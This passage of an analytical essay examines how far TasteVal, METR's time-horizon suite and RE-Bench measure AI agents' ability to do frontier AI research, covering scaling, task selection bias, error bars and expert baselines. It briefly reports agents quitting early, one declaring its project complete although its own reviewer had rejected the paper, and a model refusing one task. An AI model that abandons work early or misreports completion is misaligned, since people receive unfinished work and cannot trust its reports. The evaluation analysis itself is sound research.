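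Muon's advantage also shrinks as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. The fastest, including Muon, trained models 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficiently at 1.2 billion. The gain therefore fell from 40 to 10 per cent with a twelvefold increase in size. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about 2.5 per cent at 14 billion parameters.

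Later work is more encouraging. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also found a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a modified version gained 20 to 30 per cent, and its lead grew with longer training. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on a 72-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Muon used twice the batch size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the optimiser.

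A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW gives better results than Muon after fine-tuning once the pretraining data is large enough. Larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. The speedrun stops at a pretraining loss, so its contestants would never see the reversal. Muon clearly still works in large models, but its gain in the speedrun was a poor guide to its value there.

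### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains of the past decade grew with scale. They measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*). If the old method takes *C* operations to reach a given performance, the new one takes only *C* / *f*(*C*).

A power law shows how this gain can depend on scale. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *aC*<sup>−α</sup> with the old method and *bC*<sup>−β</sup> with the new one. Setting *b*(*C* / *f*)<sup>−β</sup> equal to *aC*<sup>−α</sup> and solving for *f* gives

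*f*(*C*) = (*a* / *b*)<sup>1/β</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − α/β</sup>

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it keeps growing with compute if β is larger than α. With hypothetical exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, *f* grows as *C*<sup>0.3</sup>, so it doubles whenever compute increases tenfold. Grok 4's training used nine million times as much compute as a TasteVal run, so *f* would be about 120 times as large at that scale. A new method that was half as efficient as the old one on a TasteVal task would then be about 60 times as efficient at Grok 4's scale, but any sensible agent working on the task would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models and help large ones.

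Most of the changes they tested don't behave like this. When they removed several modern components from a Transformer, the exponent hardly changed. The main exception was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In small models, all the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient, and adding estimates from other papers raises the total to less than 100 times. At the compute levels of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, they estimate that training became 3,360 times as efficient. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for another 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

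These are extrapolations from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and even smaller LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs could change the exponents and the totals, though the two innovations still provided most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found more improvements for small ones. If so, the history doesn't show that small-scale research has little to offer. But companies that are still scaling up have good reason to want methods that work better at larger scales.

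METR suggests that Muon may have carried over because its benefits also grow with scale. Wen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the ordinary version's benefits shrink instead. An improvement that shrinks with scale can still be useful in a large model, as long as some of the gain remains.

### Small tests at the laboratories

Frontier companies also test ideas on small models first, so a small task may be closer to their work than its size suggests. METR mentions "small derisks" (small trials that reduce the risk of an expensive run) as a cheap proxy for pretraining research. Barnett's catalogue also supports this, since many innovations later used in large models started with modest experiments.

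This is a good reason to use small tasks to test whether an agent can find promising ideas. But companies follow a promising result with larger tests, which Barnett notes may take much more compute than the original experiments. An agent can usually get the full score on an expert-written task without these larger tests. As a result, an agent that finds ten improvements, nine of which disappear in larger models, can score better than one that finds a single lasting improvement.

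A company's small experiments may also be much larger than anything that fits on one GPU. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 17,000 TasteVal budgets. Researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it, so the trend doesn't prove that the innovations require that much.

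Task writers could narrow the gap by testing each idea at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the growing advantage of Transformers with very small models because they compared trends across sizes. If a task already trains one model, repeating the experiment with models a third and a ninth as large, on proportionally less data, adds only about 12 per cent (1/9 + 1/81) to the compute. The scoring function could then reward an improvement that holds steady or grows with size over one that fades. A forecast based on the trend could still be wrong. Judging by the trend that Wen and colleagues found, Muon would have seemed worth abandoning, and finding a version that kept more of its advantage took further research on larger models.

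## How the authors' choices bias the sample

Thousands of research problems would fit on one GPU and have a clear score, but TasteVal contains only eight. The people who choose them start with problems they know and discard those that would make bad tests, rather than drawing at random from a laboratory's work. As a result, some kinds of work are far more common in the suite than in the laboratory. Some of these choices raise agents' scores and others lower them.

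### From an idea to a frozen task

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all of TasteVal's tasks themselves, spending about 30 hours on each, so the tasks cover only problems that the two of them understand. Both had previously worked on MLE-bench, a suite of repackaged Kaggle contests. Their list of topics doesn't include GPU kernels or reinforcement learning, though they don't claim the list is complete.

METR's suites began in a similar way. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein said METR tests mostly software work because the dangers it worries about most depend on programming, cybersecurity and AI research; because AI developers focus on these areas; and because a program can check the results. He added, "We're software engineers." Rein accepted that tests in the areas developers care about most may overestimate what their systems can do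 elsewhere.

An idea for a TasteVal task has to meet six criteria. Four make the tasks easier to use as tests. The task must have a continuous score, have no solution that an agent could copy, leave room for results far beyond an expert's, and allow an expert to do well within 40 H100-hours. Only the other two, that the task should resemble frontier research and that the suite should cover diverse topics, help the suite represent a laboratory's work.

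Jaffe and Sherburn check a written specification against the criteria before they program anything. This check removes problems without a clean score, which probably raises agents' scores. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors explained why in a METR note from January 2026. Companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating agents, a test's author would have to build more realistic environments than the companies have.

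The ban on copyable solutions, by contrast, lowers agents' scores because it excludes some of the everyday work that agents do best. A researcher at a company who finds a ready-made answer online will use it, and an agent could do the same.

The second gate is a set of trial runs by agents. Reviewers look for good work that scores badly, bad work that scores well, technical faults and broken rules. Fixing these problems makes the scores more accurate and could raise or lower them. But reviewers also reject or revise tasks on which agents already score at or near the maximum, which lowers scores. Suppose an agent would score 1.0 on eight of 16 candidate tasks and 0.3 on the others. It averages 0.65 on all 16, but 0.3 after reviewers reject the first eight.

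METR acknowledges in its note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This choice biases the sample most for the models in the trial runs and closely related models. A model with different strengths might have done poorly on the discarded tasks and well on the remaining ones.

In the third check, a person tries to cheat on the task and then to solve it. Closing the loopholes lowers the scores of agents that would have used them. If the person can't improve much on the starting solution within the budget, the task's author has to make the task easier or drop it. Without this rule, the expert baseline might equal the starting score, and calculating the normalised score would mean dividing by zero.

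However, the rule removes problems on which a week of work usually produces nothing, which are common in research. The suite therefore overstates how much research agents can do if they would fail on these problems too, but misses an advantage they have over people if they would succeed. The first possibility seems more likely at present, because the remaining tasks reward skilful use of known methods. An AI classifier labelled 20 per cent of the human experts' official submissions on TasteVal as tuning an existing recipe, 72 per cent as combining published components, 8 per cent as modifying a published component, and none as containing a newly invented one.

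At least two experts then attempt each task, and the best attempt sets the expert baseline. After that, Jaffe and Sherburn freeze the task, which keeps the results comparable but lets the selection go out of date. The authors chose tasks that were hard for the agents of the time, so later agents may improve faster on these tasks than on research in general. The paper doesn't say how many tasks the authors revised or discarded at each stage, which would help readers judge how strong the selection was.

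### How much the mix matters

Suppose that *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of tasks in the suite that involve work of type *k*, *q*<sub>k</sub> is that type's share of the laboratory's work, and *s*<sub>k</sub> is the agent's score on it. The suite's average differs from the laboratory's by

bias = Σ(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)*s*<sub>k</sub>

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Type of work | Share of suite (*p*) | Share of laboratory (*q*) | Agent's score (*s*) | Contribution to bias |
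|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short experiments with a clear score | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.9 | +0.540 |
| Large training runs | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.140 |
| Choosing projects | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.325 |

The agent averages 0.845 on the suite but would average only 0.52 on the laboratory's mix. If it were equally good at all three types, the bias would be zero, however unrepresentative the suite. But agents' abilities are uneven, sometimes extremely so. The METR note reports that their time horizons on computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks.

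Claude Opus 4.6's average score on AutoLab depends on the mix of tasks. It averaged 0.68 across the 36 tasks, about the same as the 0.70 it would have earned by matching every reference solution. But 25 of those tasks are ordinary programs and puzzles. If GPU kernels and model development each made up half of the suite, the same runs would average about 0.5, while the reference solutions would average 0.75.

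The formula assumes that an agent does equally well on the suite's tasks and the laboratory's tasks of the same type. Discarding saturated tasks makes this false. If *s*′<sub>k</sub> is the score on the suite's own tasks of type *k*, then

total error = Σ(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)*s*<sub>k</sub> + Σ*p*<sub>k</sub>(*s*′<sub>k</sub> − *s*<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose the author in the invented example drops the easiest short experiments, so the agent scores 0.6 on the rest instead of 0.9. The suite's average falls to 0.575, only 0.055 above the true figure, because the two biases nearly cancel.

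The biases won't keep cancelling out. A later agent might score 0.9 on the suite's short experiments and 0.95 on the laboratory's, with no improvement on the other two types. Its average would rise from 0.575 to 0.845 on the suite but only from 0.52 to 0.535 on the laboratory's mix, so the suite's average would greatly overstate the benefit to the laboratory.

### What a laboratory's work consists of

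If authors knew *q*<sub>k</sub>, they could give each type of work its proper weight. But companies publish little about how their research divides up, even when outsiders get to examine it. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated a factor of about two. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings and the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown which kinds of work slow down the rest.

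The shares also depend on whether one counts staff time or computing. A large training run can use most of a company's GPUs but only a few of its staff, while choosing projects takes staff time and hardly any computing. The shares change over time, too. Once agents can write kernels quickly, people spend more of their day on work that agents do badly, so last year's shares may give too much weight to what agents do well.

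For some types of work, *s*<sub>k</sub> is unknown as well. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an early research update on testing how well models choose experiments, notes that many benchmarks cover the engineering side of AI research and few cover the rest. METR has begun to fill this gap. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they suggest that agents are weak at some of the work that automatically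 scored suites leave out.

Data from inside companies suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from task selection.

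Even with perfect knowledge of *q*<sub>k</sub>, a small suite would be hard to correct. In the invented example, large training runs and choosing projects each make up 5 per cent of the suite, so it takes 20 tasks to include one of each. If the author reweights these 20 tasks to match the laboratory, those two tasks carry 70 per cent of the weight. Assuming that scores vary equally within each type, the variance of the new average is

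*σ*<sup>2</sup>(0.3<sup>2</sup>/18 + 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.255*σ*<sup>2</sup>

where *σ* is the standard deviation from task to task. This is about the same as for a simple average of four tasks. Reweighting removes the bias but wastes most of the sample, so it's better to write more tasks of the missing types.

### Eight tasks and a wide error bar

TasteVal's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it might be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient.

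Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew tasks at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, then drew runs within each task in the same way and recalculated the multiplier. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of results. A draw of eight from eight tasks leaves out any particular task about a third of the time and counts some others more than once, so the results vary a lot if a few tasks have unusual multipliers.

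Multipliers on TasteVal differ between tasks, often by orders of magnitude, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the authors chose. Opus 5.5's multiplier is the geometric mean of seven tasks, since the model refused the eighth. If one of the seven had a multiplier of 10, and the authors had instead written a task with a multiplier of 0.1, the mean would fall from 2.30 to 1.19. Repeating each task more often would do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

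The width of the interval implies that Opus 5.5's multiplier on a single task typically differs from its average by a factor of about 2.5. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to about 20 per cent either way would require more than 90 tasks. At TasteVal's rates, writing the extra tasks would take over 2,500 hours, and the expert attempts on them would cost about $2.4 million.

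Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the errors are highly correlated across models. If the suite contains an unusually difficult task, most models do badly on it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier.

METR's time-horizon suite has far more tasks, about 170 in the original version, but too few long ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set a firm upper limit.

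When there are few tasks, the choice of statistical model also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier models less. The January note estimates that measuring the horizon at which agents succeed 99 per cent of the time would take far more tasks, about 300 highly diverse ones for each range of task lengths.

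Bootstrapping measures chance variation among tasks like those in the suite, but not bias, because every redrawn sample consists of tasks that met the same selection criteria. Suppose scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.2 from task to task. Eight tasks would give an interval of 0.845 ± 0.14, and 800 tasks chosen the same way would give 0.845 ± 0.014. The larger suite would only make people more confident in the wrong number, since neither interval includes the laboratory's 0.52.

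Random selection would remove the bias, but eight tasks would still be too few to cover a laboratory's work reliably. If a type of work made up 10 per cent of the total, a random sample of eight tasks would miss it about 43 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>).

### METR's critics and its reply

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that results on METR's time-horizon suite, which includes the seven RE-Bench tasks, are almost no evidence of how soon AI will replace skilled workers. He cites ways in which METR itself says the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake seldom does much harm. He adds that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the half of the tasks that METR rated messier.

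Witkin also argues that many tasks are contaminated. About 34 per cent of tasks in the full HCAST collection, the source of 97 of METR's tasks, have public solutions. METR used tasks from 46 HCAST families, or groups of similar tasks, and Witkin identified 35 of them. Eleven of these have public solutions, and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. Together these are 60 per cent of the families he identified, but the share of tasks may be different because families can vary in size. Public solutions give a model the chance to memorise answers, but they don't prove that it did.

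Other critics focus on the kind of work METR leaves out. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the tasks take a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that the tasks tend to have a definite end and need no outside context, unlike most real jobs.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but the January note responds to many of the same criticisms. Its author concedes that selection bias is possible and that the tasks are self-contained and require little prior knowledge of a codebase. The author adds that every benchmark has to balance realism and diversity against the costs of building and running it. METR kept the suite small because it put quality before quantity. Rein similarly said in the AXRP interview that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult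 part of the work.

The note's main defence is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. If the suite inflates every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. Witkin replies that the errors aren't uniform. For example, contamination affects some tasks more than others. Specialists might also finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, but would take about as long on the shortest ones.

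An error that changes over time would distort the trend. If the measured horizon doubles every four months but the suite's exaggeration factor doubles every 12 months, the true horizon doubles every six months, because 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. The exaggeration might grow if companies train each new model on more problems that a program can grade.

There is little evidence on whether this has happened. On the four TasteVal tasks with the score withheld, Opus 5.0 kept 49 per cent of its usual compute multiplier and the older Opus 4.5 kept 40 per cent. The newer model didn't seem to depend more on a clear score, but the intervals are too wide to rule this out. METR found similar doubling times in several other fields, but slower progress in self-driving. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objected that the benchmarks for those fields have the same problems with realism, and that many of their task lengths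 are annotators' guesses.

METR's defence works better for the long-run trend than for recent changes in it. Horizons have grown so much since 2019 that even a large error would change the average doubling time only slightly. But according to the note, most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. Rein described a more direct test, in which METR would set aside tasks that differ systematically from the rest and check whether results on the main suite predict results on them. METR had not tried this at the time of the interview.

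### Public and secret tasks

Witkin could look for contamination because METR had published information about its tasks. Nobody outside the project can examine TasteVal in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the eight tasks only as a group, so a reader can't tell whether one or five of them involve selecting data, and therefore can't estimate *p*<sub>k</sub>. Readers also can't check the authors' claim that the tasks resemble frontier research. The published example shows what a task looks like, but the authors didn't use it, so readers can learn little from it about the mix of tasks.

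Keeping the tasks secret protects a small suite. If one of eight tasks leaked and a model's multiplier on it rose tenfold, the model's average would rise by a third. A company could also train its models on similar problems if it knew exactly what the suite contained. The protection isn't complete, because the 24 experts have seen the tasks they attempted, and testing a model through its maker's online service sends the task instructions to the maker.

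Authors could reveal more without giving away solutions. They could publish the number of tasks of each type, let independent researchers inspect the tasks in confidence, or release retired tasks. They could also publish half of the suite and keep the rest secret. A model that did much better on the public half would probably have trained on it. But this needs a larger suite, because with four tasks in each half and multipliers that vary as much as Opus 5.5's, even a threefold difference could be due to chance.

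## Comparing agents with human experts under the same limits

An agent can beat human experts when both have two hours but lose to them when both have eight. The agent reads the instructions in seconds and can have a standard method running within minutes, while a person may spend the first hours reading the code and getting anything to run. Later, the agent may start to repeat itself, while the person understands the problem better and chooses better experiments. In an invented example, the agent scores 0.5 after two hours and 0.6 after eight, while the person's score rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone who saw only the two-hour results would think the agent was five times as good.

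### RE-Bench as the first comparison

In RE-Bench's original results, the frontier models of late 2024 seem to have levelled off after about two hours, while the experts kept improving, according to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, an unsigned page in a directory of benchmarks. AI CERTs, a trade site, reports that METR tested two models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two different agent programs.

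RE-Bench also has a 32-hour human result, which Zhang and colleagues explain is the best of four independent eight-hour attempts. Separate attempts give four chances of a lucky score, but they do not let a person build on what the first eight hours taught them, as 32 hours in a row would. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether one person keeps improving after the eighth hour. An agent that levels off after two hours would also do better to spend 32 hours on many short attempts than on one long one.

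Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the Gemini 2.5 models on the same tasks, especially on the scaling-law task and on speeding up the fine-tuning script. Its overall score was still substantially below the company's alert threshold, the level meant to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous ability to do AI research.

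METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so its time horizons give a rougher indication of how later models compare with people. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, so by their curve it would reach the human pass mark in well under half of its attempts at an eight-hour task. The later estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies that it would do so in more than half of its attempts, but the interval around that estimate is wide enough that the rate could also be below half.

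### Whether agents still level off

Some newer agents also make most of their progress early. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that scores typically stopped rising after about nine hours. After that, the agents spent much of their budget on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments, which is consistent with them losing track of their work as their context filled up.

Other agents stop early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two that had days for a research project, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never revised its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Even on PostTrainBench, where the agent has a clear score to improve, the testers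 had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

But more time can also help a great deal. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks that must be the right difficulty for another model. When the time limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score nearly tripled, from 0.184 to 0.541. To find the right difficulty, the agent has to run the other model on a draft, see how often it succeeds and adjust the draft, and 45 minutes leaves little time for that.

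*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that an agent called Malena, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved steadily with longer time limits. The prompts were almost identical except for the time limit and the reminders of how much time was left. But the agent's results after the same number of hours varied considerably with the total time it had been promised, which suggests that the limit affected how much it explored.

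### TasteVal's experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Before each expert saw the task, Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a high-level summary of the problem and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. The models got no such preparation, though they had presumably been trained on much of the literature and could search the web during the attempt.

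At least two experts attempted each task with the same budgets as the models, and only the best attempt counted. The main budget is GPU time, which removes much of the early advantage that agents have under a wall-clock limit.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they worked through the same Coder as the models. A brilliant researcher who programs slowly should therefore do as well as one who programs fast. The Coder was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it had no information about whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

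### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute experts need to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If experts need 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert ends at 1.0 and the model ends at 1.5, having first reached 1.0 after 20 hours, they divide the expert's full budget of 40 hours by 20 to get a multiplier of 2. If the model does worse, they divide the time the expert took to reach the model's final score by the model's full budget. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert baseline reached o1's final score in about 7 per cent of o1's 40-hour budget, or less than three hours.

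This rule counts the weaker run's whole time budget even if that run stopped improving early. If the expert in the example made no progress after hour 25, the expert took 25 hours to reach 1.0 and the model took 20, a ratio of 1.25, yet the multiplier would still be 2. Counting the full budget is defensible because the expert's last 15 hours produced nothing better, but it makes the gap between the runs look larger whichever side is ahead.

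The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient as the experts on one task and half as efficient on another gets 1, where an ordinary average would give 1.25.

The comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level. All models that fail to match the expert's first submission get the same multiplier, and a model that beats the expert's best score gets no credit for the extra improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multipliers relative to the experts. If a new model needed half as much compute as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier would be 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. The conversion factors vary up to ninefold between tasks. The newest models' multipliers thus depend partly on how they compare with Opus 5.0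 and on how accurately the gap between Opus 5.0 and the experts has been estimated.

### What the models achieved

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
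| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Four models have multipliers above 1, but only Opus 5.5's interval excludes 1. The interval also excludes 1 for the version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking during experiments, which scored 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96). How much a model thinks can decide whether it beats the experts. The ordinary Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest.

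In RE-Bench, people catch up with agents if they have enough time, but that pattern doesn't clearly appear here. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would have put the experts ahead, although the human scores varied widely.

Neither the models nor the experts won by inventing new methods. The models' 540 classified submissions contained no more new methods than the experts' did, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. In runs at least half as efficient as the experts, the models mostly combined published components, as the experts did, while in less efficient runs they mostly tuned existing recipes.

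Models may also do worse where there are no quick results to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 per cent.

### Two speeds of progress

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. The final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no significant acceleration. The multiplier can accelerate while the score does not because extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

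Suppose the best expert scores 0.85 after 20 GPU-hours and 1.00 after 40, so doubling the compute adds 0.15. A model that is twice as efficient scores 0.85 after 10 GPU-hours and 1.00 after 20. If doubling its compute again also adds 0.15, it scores 1.15 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 15 per cent higher than the expert's. Opus 5.5's results are close to this, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 and a final score of 1.14. If every further doubling of efficiency also added 0.15, a model would need nearly seven doublings to raise its score from 1 to 2. At one doubling every three months, that would take about 20 months.

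The scores in the table flatten in a similar way as the multiplier rises. Over the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose roughly tenfold and the final score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold in less than a year, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. Efficiency grew faster in the second period, but each doubling added less to the score, so the score's growth rate hardly changed.

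The multiplier and the final score also measure different things. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, its multiplier relative to that expert depends only on how soon it did so, while its final score depends only on its result at the end of the run. Fable 5.1, for instance, has a higher multiplier than Opus 5.0 but a slightly lower final score. The multiplier is more useful for estimating how much GPU time an agent could save, and the final score for getting the best possible model from 40 hours of work.

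The acceleration is fairly well supported, at least on these eight tasks. A single exponential trend fits the multipliers poorly, and a statistical test puts the break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on that date in 48 per cent of samples and usually at a nearby release in the rest. Without the two newest models, 82 per cent of the samples still showed a break. Comparing every model directly with the experts, without the conversions through GPT-4 and Opus 5.0, gave a similar recent doubling time.

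It is less clear why progress sped up. One possibility is that models got better at predicting how experiments would turn out, which would let them skip those likely to fail. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. They divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next in that run. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, and chance variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of this gap, but their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. This steady improvement may have contributed to the rise in efficiency, but it doesn't explain a sudden acceleration.

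### One agent in both roles

Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder could make a model look worse than it is, because the Researcher can't read the code or watch for problems in it. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 write its own code. Over six runs on each of the eight tasks, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

The ratio between the two is 1.05, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still help or hurt noticeably. The test also wasn't perfectly matched, because the single agent used the highest reasoning setting for everything, while the Coder in the main runs used a lower one. The single agent cost about half as much in model fees, $101 a run compared with $190, which is a good reason to prefer it if nobody needs to separate research from programming.

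No human expert did both jobs, so there is no similar check for people. The experts seem to have found the split harder. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per run from the experts with the best attempts, compared with about 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were rejected because they left out details that the Coder needed. The experts learned, and their rejection rate was 69 per cent lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten. Rejected experiments use no GPU time, so the direct effect on the experts' scores was probably small.

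The experts also asked many more questions than the models did about what the Coder was doing. A separate model answered these questions from the Coder's logs. All 24 experts asked questions, with a median of 28 per run, while 31 per cent of model runs included none. For researchers who normally find ideas by looking through code and intermediate results, these questions can't fully replace that access.

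### Experts who are new to the problem

TasteVal's experts knew their fields but not the specific problems, which may make the models look better than they would against a company's own specialists. Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity can matter, using five recent issues in METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so an agent that matched a contractor could still be far behind a maintainer.

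The gap on TasteVal is probably smaller. The tasks are new and self-contained, so nobody has spent years with the code, and the paid reading gave the experts some of the background they lacked. But an expert who had spent months on data selection would already know which ideas tend to fail and wouldn't need to use GPU time testing them. If such a specialist used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best TasteVal experts, Opus 5.5's lead would disappear.

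METR similarly says that the testers for its time-horizon suite were skilled professionals, but that the best engineers, such as those at frontier laboratories, would have finished the tasks faster. A task rated at eight hours might take such an engineer five, so the agents' time horizons would be shorter if measured against the best engineers.

### AI tools and repeated attempts

RE-Bench's experts could use AI tools, which, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, makes agents look weaker by comparison. TasteVal's experts could not use them for research decisions. Whether experts should have AI help depends on what the comparison is for. A company that wants to know what it would gain from letting agents run experiments on their own should compare them with its researchers as they work now, using AI. Testing whether models have overtaken human judgment requires people who work without it.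 Opus 5.5 beat people who had no AI help with their research decisions, but a person who could discuss each experiment with Opus 5.5 might do better still.

Which attempts count can matter as much. Suppose three experts score 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 on a task and an agent averages 0.9. The agent beats the experts' average of 0.8 but loses to the best expert. RE-Bench's pass mark in the time-horizon study is an average over people, while TasteVal compares a model's average over six runs with the best of about three experts per task. This favours the experts, because the best of three attempts is partly luck.

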